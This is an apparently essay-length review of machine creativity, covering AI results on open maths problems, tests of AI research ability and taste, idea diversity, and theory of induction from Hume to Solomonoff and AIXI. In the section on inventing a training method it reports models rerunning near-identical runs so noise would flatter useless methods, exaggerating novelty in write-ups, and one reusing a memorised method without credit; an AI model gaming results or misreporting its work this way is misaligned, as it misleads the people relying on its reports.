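Creativity may not be a separate ability from learning. A learner searches for a model that fits its data, much as an inventor searches for something worth having. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Creative blocks* argues that creativity must involve some form of search, and that experience with similar problems makes the search more efficient. If so, a good enough learner would be original without needing a separate ability for it.

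Legg and Hutter's definition partly supports this. Their sum covers every computable environment, including ones that give a reward only for a proof missing from a given library. An agent that did well in all of them would have to invent whenever invention was rewarded. The reply also works in practice where checking is easy and reliable. Boden reports that an early evolutionary program produced a procedure for sorting numbers, and a computer can easily check whether a list is in order.

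In these cases, however, the learner achieves originality only after the environment or the programmer has supplied a way to recognise it. The learner also needs a way to produce things unlike its past examples, and fitting those examples can work against this. A model trained to predict text gives the highest probability to what people usually write. Making it choose less likely words produces more new sentences, but also more nonsense. Sims allowed his program to make drastic changes and got startling images that never settled into a style. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes and got images that he could not have imagined, but that were still recognisably his. Which approach is better depends on what the images are for, so past data alone cannot settle the question.

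Without a ready-made way to check whether an idea is valuable, a learner has to infer its value from what people have valued before. This works for ideas that resemble old successes, but it can fail for ideas that break the rules used to judge them. Doctors made this mistake when they reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. A program trained only on the medical opinion of his day would have learned to reject the idea too, however well it learned. To find out that he was right, it would have needed to compare death rates on wards where doctors did and didn't wash their hands.

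## How original is the work that AI systems produce?

Mathematics is the easiest place to look for originality in machines. A solution to an open problem is new to everyone, and a computer can check it. People have also already worked on the problem, which is some evidence that a solution would be valuable. Other kinds of research lack these advantages, and it can take months to find out whether an idea was any good.

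### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, based on how often papers mention them, as resolved in the six months before early December 2026. Fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI systems solved some of the recent problems alone, and people solved others with heavy AI assistance. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's internal Claude models.

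Sceptics had suspected that AI was mostly good at finding counterexamples. The number 9 is enough to refute the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, so a program can keep guessing until something works. But a proof has to cover every case. The mathematician Timothy Gowers drew this distinction in August, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, although he added that language models could prove difficult statements too.

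Later figures don't support the suspicion. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The comparison isn't exact, because people have had decades to find the easy counterexamples, but a system that could do little except guess would have a much higher share of counterexamples.

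OpenAI's release of October 6 contained a similar proportion of counterexamples. It consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, classed 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. They also report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6 per cent of what it tried. That rate is remarkably high for major open problems, especially as each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

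### How new are the ideas?

A new theorem can be proved using old ideas. One of the October papers concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. The paper proved the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues rate its originality as possibly "nothing much". The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole hypothesis.

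In Boden's terms this looks like combinational creativity, and so does a case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and noted that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

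Another October proof concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution. Mathematicians settled the version about whole-number solutions in 1970, but the version about fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers inside the fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof does not need that definition. Dropping an assumption about how the problem must be solved is closer to what Boden means by transformation, though the proof changed only the strategy and not the rules of mathematics.

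OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication is harder to classify. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. With the best possible method, doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 for very large matrices.

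The answer was a surprising fact, but the question, the permitted operations and the standard of proof all stayed the same, so the result is exploratory on Boden's scheme. It marks the edge of a space that people had been exploring since the 1960s. Kekulé's benzene ring, by contrast, required a change to the theory itself. If the matrix proof contains a transformation, it is more likely to be in the argument that no faster method exists, because earlier researchers had no way to rule out an exponent of 2. Other mathematicians adopting that argument as a tool would be evidence of a transformation.

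Even a counterexample can contain a reusable idea. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, people had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in them could do all sorts of new things.

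### Inventing a method

AI systems have a much weaker record in AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new way of training language models. The target was the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time.

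GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training down. Over equal training time, it achieved 15 per cent, and it appeared to copy earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5 reached 2 per cent, which amounts to no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and both exaggerated the novelty of their methods in their write-ups.

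Epoch AI's test has one serious weakness as a measure of originality, because it compares two attempts with a published success. Many human attempts to improve a training method also fail, and few people write papers about them. Giving several human researchers the same 3,000 hours would show how often a person reaches 15 per cent. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that either model had a good new idea.

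Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer each question. The original authors then graded its papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

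Both papers failed clearly, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, but originality was not the main reason. It received 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 out of 4 for the other, and no other criterion scored higher on either. The authors said that Opus's first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Opus started with its most ambitious idea, and the trouble came when it tested that idea on a small or artificial data set, gave up after a poor result and settled for something weaker. In the project on personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed itself to a method after five.

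Opus also had access to AI reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. Opus responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. The copy, acting as judge, gave correct verdicts, but they did not lead Opus, the generator, to produce anything better. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these verdicts may not show good judgment, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done equally well.

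The authors may have judged the papers harshly, because they knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that a quirk of Opus or its software caused the failures.

### Judging what is worth doing

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and experiments "taste". Two tests from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models have it.

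Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the best model may have done little better than chance. Newer models did not improve on this. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two models scored near chance and one scored below it.

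Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts in a test of eight tasks, which included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the model under test proposed experiments in words, and a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. The 24 human experts worked through the same coding AI, with the same limit of 40 GPU-hours. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

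The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. In TASTE, a model judges a proposal before anyone has run an experiment. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem, and after each experiment it sees a number showing whether the idea worked. This quick feedback reduces the need for foresight, but the model still needs some, since trying experiments at random would use up its 40 hours. TasteVal also doesn't require the model to judge whether the problem is worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked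 results.

The two tests also define a correct answer differently. TASTE compares a model's choices with experts' preferences, so a model that correctly disagreed with the experts would lose marks. TasteVal uses the measured result, which makes it the better evidence about the skill it covers. But TASTE covers a skill for which measured results arrive slowly and sometimes never.

*rTaste* (2026) suggests that AI models' ability to propose experiments is improving at a different rate from their ability to choose among them. The models read a new paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the proposals that AI judges considered non-obvious and beyond the original paper. The models were worse at judging their own proposals. They predicted outcomes somewhat better than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment a model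 picked as its best was better than the first one it wrote.

### Variety

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give highly similar answers to open-ended requests, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer the same request. An idea can therefore look original to one user even though many others receive it too. If several models independently produce the same fresh-sounding metaphor, together they have contributed only one.

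In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in research ideas. They gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with one another and with papers that people published in 2026. Their diversity score falls when a proposal shares features such as its problem, motivation or method with similar proposals, and rare features count for more.

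In machine learning systems, one of the four fields, the human papers scored 85 per cent for diversity of ideas. Given only the field to work in, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17 per cent and Llama 4 Scout scored 35 per cent. When the agents were assigned topics and shown one another's earlier proposals, these scores rose to 53 and 72 per cent. A good deal of the sameness therefore comes from giving every copy of a model the same starting point, which human researchers never have. A thousand runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question a thousand times than like a thousand researchers. This doesn't explain the similarity between different companies' models, which may come from training on much the same text in much the same way.

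Zhong and colleagues also measured how well the proposals covered the ideas in the human papers. On average, the models' coverage was 18 per cent of the human papers' coverage of one another's ideas. The models often found the same problems as people but rarely the same methods. A proposal that resembles no human paper might be the most original of all, so experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper, so most of the unusual ideas seem to have been unusual because they were weak.

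This evidence has limits. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts were predicting which would succeed. Several of the models, including Flash-Lite and Scout, are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

### Can models only recombine human text?

A popular explanation for all these shortcomings is that a model trained on human text can only recombine what people have written. Whether this is true depends on what counts as recombination. If recombination includes any arrangement of existing words, symbols and logical steps, the claim is true, but equally true of people, since every proof, including Euclid's, is a sequence of permitted steps. The claim also wouldn't rule out combinational creativity.

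A more interesting version of the claim predicts that models cannot reach results that require a new idea. The mathematical results are strong evidence against this. Nobody had written down the proofs that settled the open problems, and in several cases experts had tried for decades to solve them with the same published ideas available. The technique from the unit-distance result is particularly good evidence, because specialists who knew the literature found it new enough to use in a problem of their own.

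The explanation is also out of date about how models learn. After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they make many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that this is a genuine process of variation and selection, like the one the psychologist Donald Campbell used to explain how knowledge grows, and that it can produce new knowledge, such as a method that appears nowhere in the model's training text.

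The argument works only where something can select the successful attempts, and where the model sometimes produces one. If a proof needs an idea that the model would try once in a billion attempts, and training allows a thousand, the model will almost certainly never try it during training. Training can approach the idea in steps if easier problems reward parts of it, but human text still strongly influences where the search begins. These limits fit the pattern across kinds of research fairly well. Models have done best in mathematics, where a proof can be checked, and worst at deciding which unproven research direction deserves a month of work. This pattern doesn't establish the cause, because mathematics may also be easier for models in other ways.

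A fair test of the recombination claim would have to rule out several simpler explanations for a success, most obviously that somebody had already found the answer. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* are a better source of questions because they have no known solution and a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution.

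Models may also recall a method that the testers think is new to them. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. The model searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", built part of the method and did not mention where the idea came from. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memory.

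Tests also need to control for human help and luck. Only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts that produced them, so readers can't tell whether a person suggested a promising route for the others. Testers should also publish the number of failed attempts and use new runs to check that any measured gain wasn't noise.

ARC Prize intends ARC-AGI-4 to require new ideas, and it could help if its tasks are unlike any that developers have trained their models on. A stricter experiment would be to train a model only on text from before a particular discovery and see whether it could make the discovery itself. For example, a model trained on no chemistry later than 1864 could try to explain the known behaviour of benzene. If it proposed a ring, it could not have taken the idea from Kekulé, who published it in 1865. However, there may not be enough text from before 1865 to train a model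 capable of trying.

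## Can anything learn with no prior assumptions?

One attraction of starting from a blank slate is that nobody could accuse the system of merely recombining human text it had never read. A learner can do without human data and without built-in knowledge of its subject, but it can't do without an inductive bias. The argument, which is nearly three centuries old, is that a learner that favours no generalisation over any other has no way to get from the cases it has seen to the ones it hasn't.

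### Hume's bread

Bread has nourished us in the past, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume (1748), in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what justifies this expectation. It assumes that the future will resemble the past, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Any argument for this principle is either a priori or empirical. An a priori argument can't rule out a change in the course of nature, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf will fail to nourish us. An empirical argument is circular, because inferring that patterns will continue from the fact that they usually have already assumes the principle.

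Hume thought that people expect bread to nourish them and flame to be hot because of "custom", or habit, rather than reasoning, and he didn't conclude that they should give up these expectations. He regarded custom as a natural instinct, and evolution is the obvious modern explanation for it. In machine learning terms, custom is an inductive bias. People can't have learned all of it from experience, because without some such habit, experience would not have led them to expect anything.

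Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, made the corresponding point about programs. Suppose a program has no bias and keeps every possible rule that fits its examples. For any new case, half of these rules give the label "yes" and half give "no", because each rule is matched by another that differs from it only on that case. The program can repeat the labels it has already seen, but it has no basis for labeling any other case.

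### Counting the possible worlds

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) turned this into what is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. A small case is easy to check by hand.

Suppose there are only three kinds of mushroom, white, brown and red, and each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are eight possible worlds. A learner finds out whether white and brown mushrooms are safe, then has to guess about red ones. In the table, one learner always guesses that red mushrooms are like brown ones, and the other always guesses the opposite.

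| White | Brown | Red | "Same as brown" | "Opposite of brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
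| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four worlds out of eight, and a cleverer one would do no better. Once a learner knows about the white and brown mushrooms, two worlds remain, which differ only in the red mushroom. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right in one of them and wrong in the other. This holds for all four combinations of white and brown, so the total is always four out of eight. If there were twenty kinds of mushroom and the learner had tested nineteen, it would still average 50 per cent on the last.

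Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results from previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. All the methods therefore have the same distribution of results across the histories, as well as the same average.

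In general, take a finite set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and let *f* be the true labelling. A learner *A* receives a sample *S* of labelled inputs that leaves at least one input out, and it returns a rule *A*(*S*). Let *L* be the share of inputs outside the sample that this rule gets wrong. Then for every learner *A*

E[*L*(*A*(*S*), *f*)] = 1/2, with every possible labelling *f* equally likely

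The theorem counts only inputs outside the sample, since otherwise a learner that memorised its examples would beat one that forgot them. It also needs a scoring rule that marks each answer either right or wrong. Wolpert showed that learners can differ under other rules, such as squared error. If "safe" is 0 and "poisonous" is 1, a learner that always answers 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, whereas one that always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The second learner has a lower error only because it hedges, and it has learned no more about red mushrooms than the first.

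Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and keeping the method that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts it worst. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that the two policies do equally well on average over all possible worlds. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and concedes that worlds in which it wins are difficult to construct.

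### Are all worlds equally likely?

The result depends on giving every labelling the same weight, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss decided the label for each kind of mushroom. In such a world, facts about white and brown mushrooms carry no information about red ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore describe the uniform average as, in effect, an assumption that learning is impossible.

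Wolpert doesn't claim that the real world is like this. By 2020 he was presenting the uniform average as a mathematical tool, and his main lesson was that an algorithm does well only if it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. In 1996, however, he had argued that anyone who favours a particular algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert first had to justify his uniform average.

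They are right about that, but the case against a bias-free learner doesn't depend on the average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the weaker claim that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. It follows that no learner can succeed in every situation where success is possible. Suppose white and brown mushrooms are safe and red ones are poisonous. A learner that predicts red mushrooms will be like brown ones is wrong, while one that predicts the opposite is right.

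They also argue that many standard algorithms work from both data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that a person has chosen to suit the job. Fitting a straight line to the prices of flats is reasonable if prices rise roughly in proportion to area, and whoever chose the line is responsible for that assumption. This is a good defence of ordinary statistics, but it doesn't help a blank-slate learner much, because such a learner has to pick its own model. The system as a whole then works from data alone, and its bias lies in how it picks that model.

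### A bet on simplicity

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias broad enough to cover almost anything a learner might meet. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces it to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps every theory that fits but gives simpler theories more weight.

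The predictor considers every program that its reference machine could run. It discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far and lets the rest vote on what comes next. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so the prior probability of a sequence *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit. A 5-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 9-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the predictor gives the next symbol a 16/17 chance of being 0, or about 94 per cent. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the first program no longer fits and only the second remains.

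This predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of 0s and 1s that a program generates without randomness. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a short proof of a general version of this result. Suppose the program is *K* bits long. It always remains consistent with the data, so *M* always gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−*K*). Whenever the predictor guesses wrongly, it must have given the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most *K* times, because the probability can't fall below 2^(−*K*). If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

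When the source is partly random, like a biased coin, mistakes are unavoidable, but the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) gives the bound in this case:

E[Σ (predicted probability − true probability)²] ≤ (*K* ln 2) ÷ 2

The sum covers every prediction the system will ever make, even if there are infinitely many. For *K* = 1,000 the limit is about 347, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000.

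Rathmanner and Hutter regard Occam's razor as the answer to the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert replies that work of this kind just assumes a particular prior and then finds that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorem. He is correct, and Hume would also have asked what justifies preferring short programs. Bennett favors a different broad bias, choosing the hypothesis that rules out least instead of the shortest one.

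Still, this assumption is very weak. The guarantee requires only that some program, possibly using random numbers, could have generated the data. This includes the coin-tossing world, because a short program can describe a fair coin. The predictor soon settles on 50 per cent, and no one could do better. It therefore gains a lot from patterns in the data while losing very little when there are none.

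No computer can run this predictor. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything and others never print at all, and no general procedure can tell them apart. A computer could run every program for longer and longer, and the total would rise, but there would be no way to tell how much was still missing. Solomonoff, whom Hutter quotes, thought the method could serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard'" for practical ones.

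The guarantee is also weak early on. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits and the learner has seen only 500 symbols, it could have been wrong every time without exceeding the bound. The choice of reference machine matters for the same reason. If switching machines adds 300 bits to the shortest program, the bound rises by 300 mistakes. That is trivial over a billion predictions but could be disastrous for a robot in its first hour.

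### When the learner has to act

Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that chooses actions. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights after each observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Solomonoff's predictor eventually overcomes a poorly chosen reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI may never do so.

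For example, suppose an agent has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.3 every turn, and the right one would give 1. An unlucky prior assigns 90 per cent probability to a world in which the left lever also gives 0.3 but touching the right one ends all rewards forever. The agent therefore expects an average of only 0.1 a turn from the right lever, so it pulls the left one. Because the left lever gives 0.3 in both worlds, the agent learns nothing about which world it is in and keeps pulling that lever for the rest of its life.

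Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior "dogmatic". They proved that for any computable policy, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the expected reward stays above a small threshold. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the prior keeps it following a policy that is right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

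The predictor avoids this trap because it sees the correct answer whether or not it guessed it, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. This is a serious problem for self-directed learning, because a system that chooses its own data can avoid the data that would correct its bias. Engineers can make the agent explore, which means trying actions that look bad. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent that eventually performs well on average with any reference machine, but it has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. They also note that a far-sighted agent can learn to act well without being made to explore in a class of environments where it can always get back to where it was, a condition that a video game with a restart button comes much closer to meeting than a busy road does.

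### Do real networks prefer simple patterns?

Neural networks may have a rough version of Solomonoff's bias. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for it in several ways.

A network that predicts labels well can also compress them. If there are ten possible labels and the network gives the correct one a probability of 90 per cent, storing that label takes about 0.15 bits instead of 3.3. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of image collections and of tables of data. For the image collections and most of the tables, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than a plain list of the labels. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much, so these labels weren't random. However, people seldom collect and publish data in which they expect no pattern.

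Next, they trained a kind of network designed for photographs on tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts. They turned each column of a table into one pixel. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related, but in these images they were not. The networks still predicted new rows well. A mathematical bound based on how far a trained network can be compressed accounted for most of this success. The experiment shows that a badly mismatched bias need not prevent learning, though a better-matched network might have learned more from the same rows.

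Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences from formulas of different lengths. The formula (2 + *i*) × *i*, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, which contained plenty of regular sequences. The researchers therefore ran a simpler version of the test on untrained copies of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random weights. These copies also produced repetitive sequences such as 0000000000 far more often than a fair coin would, and trained copies produced them even more often.

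The result from the untrained models is the most relevant to a blank slate, because those networks had not been trained on any data. But "simple" in that test meant only that a short unit repeats, and a tendency to repeat is much narrower than a general preference for short programs. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they may be unable to carry out a short program that runs for a long time, even though it is simple by Solomonoff's standard. The models of 2026 reduce this limitation by reasoning at length in text and saving notes.

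Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can replace many specialised ones. In one experiment they combined a small image network, which did well on small datasets, with a large one that did well on big datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did about as well as the better network on both kinds of dataset, with no person choosing between them. They also calculated that a system could choose the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-back examples. With a probability above 99 per cent, the measured error would be within 3.4 percentage points of the model's true error. A system can therefore get much of its bias from data, although this method requires training all 100 million models first.

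### The price of a weak bias

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts determine whether a mushroom is safe, so that there are 1,024 kinds of mushroom. Each label the learner sees can, at best, halve the number of rules that fit all the labels so far.

| What the learner assumes | Rules to choose from | Labels needed, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^1,024 | 1,024, one for every kind |
| A program of up to 30 bits gives the rule | About 2 billion | 31 |
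| A single fact decides | 20 | 5 |

With no assumptions, the learner has to test every kind of mushroom, so it never generalises. The assumption about short programs is far weaker than the assumption about a single fact, yet in the best case it requires only 26 more labels. It also requires much more computation, because the learner may have to try two billion programs. Allowing programs to be one bit longer adds one label but doubles the number of programs to try. At a billion programs a second, trying every program of up to 30 bits takes about two seconds, and trying all those of up to 100 bits takes about 80 trillion years.

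Training a neural network avoids this search by adjusting weights a little at a time, but it doesn't guarantee finding the shortest rule, and it usually needs many more examples than the table suggests. No theorem gives how many more examples it needs for the problems people care about, so researchers have to measure this by experiment. In one such experiment, the networks trained from scratch on ARC puzzles scored far below the competition's winners.

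## How much do animals and infants start with?

People are the usual evidence that a system can become generally competent by learning. A six-year-old can speak a language, find the way around town and roughly tell what other people want, all without having read the internet. If infants start almost blank, some learning method can produce these abilities from a few years of experience, and a machine could in principle use it. If infants start with a lot built in, their fast learning is much weaker evidence that a blank-slate machine could do the same.

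### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks animals and infants start with a fair amount of knowledge. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The object system, for example, represents things as solid and as continuing to exist when they are out of sight. These systems work automatically and unconsciously, and adults still use them. But the information they represent is limited. For example, if a toy duck and a shoe take turns appearing from behind a screen, ten-month-olds show no surprise when the screen is removed and only one of them is there.

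Some of the best evidence comes from animal experiments, because experimenters can control everything the animals see. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues raised rats in the dark, then placed them on a platform with an apparent drop on one side and a shallow step on the other. A sheet of glass made both sides equally safe. The rats avoided the drop the first time they were in the light.

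Human newborns can't walk, so researchers usually measure how long they look at things. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) tested babies in a Paris maternity hospital at an average age of 49 hours. For two minutes, each baby heard syllables in groups of a fixed size, either 4 or 12. The baby then saw pictures of 4 or 12 coloured shapes while the sounds continued, and an observer timed the baby's gaze without knowing which picture was showing. Groups of 4 and 12 syllables lasted equally long, so babies couldn't tell them apart by duration. Half the babies heard the smaller number and half the larger, so a general preference for pictures with more shapes couldn't explain a preference for the matching picture.

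Fifteen of the 16 babies looked longer at the picture whose number matched the sounds. Another 15 out of 16 did so when the numbers were 6 and 18. When the numbers were 4 and 8, only 11 of 16 did, which is not statistically significant. The newborns therefore seem to have a real but very coarse sense of number.

One reason for caution is that the experimenters excluded 50 babies, mostly for fussing or falling asleep, and kept only 48. Another is that the direction of the effect changes with age. In *Predicting sights from sounds* (Feigenson, 2011), six-month-olds looked longer at pictures that did *not* match the sounds. If either direction can count as success, a chance difference is more likely to be mistaken for a real effect. Some well-known infant results have also failed to replicate. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* reports that four laboratories tested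 96 infants and could not reproduce a 1999 finding by Marcus and colleagues that infants learn abstract patterns of syllables. The number result has held up better so far. *Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth* (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 21 newborns and found a weaker response to pictures that matched the number of sounds.

Whether to call such abilities innate depends partly on the definition. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, counts a system as innate if it works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things the system applies to. This definition allows for much development in the womb. In fetal mice, for example, the eyes produce waves of activity that resemble the patterns an animal sees as it walks forward, so the brain may be training on data it generates itself. Spelke concedes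 that it is hard to tell whether the number system is innate.

### What fits in a genome

A colt can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time to learn how. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues from cases like this that most animal behaviour comes from evolution rather than clever learning. His most persuasive example is that closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the way their biological parents did.

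Zador describes evolution as a slow outer loop of learning, which extracts regularities over many generations, and an animal's own learning as a fast inner loop. Training a neural network from random weights has to do the work of both. On this view it is unfair to compare a network's training data with what one child sees and hears, because the child has also inherited the results of evolution.

But the child can't have inherited a finished brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of every connection would need

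10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Listing every connection in a human brain would take roughly 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room to list every connection. The human genome has to contain rules for wiring instead. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects that it is useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are more likely to be general.

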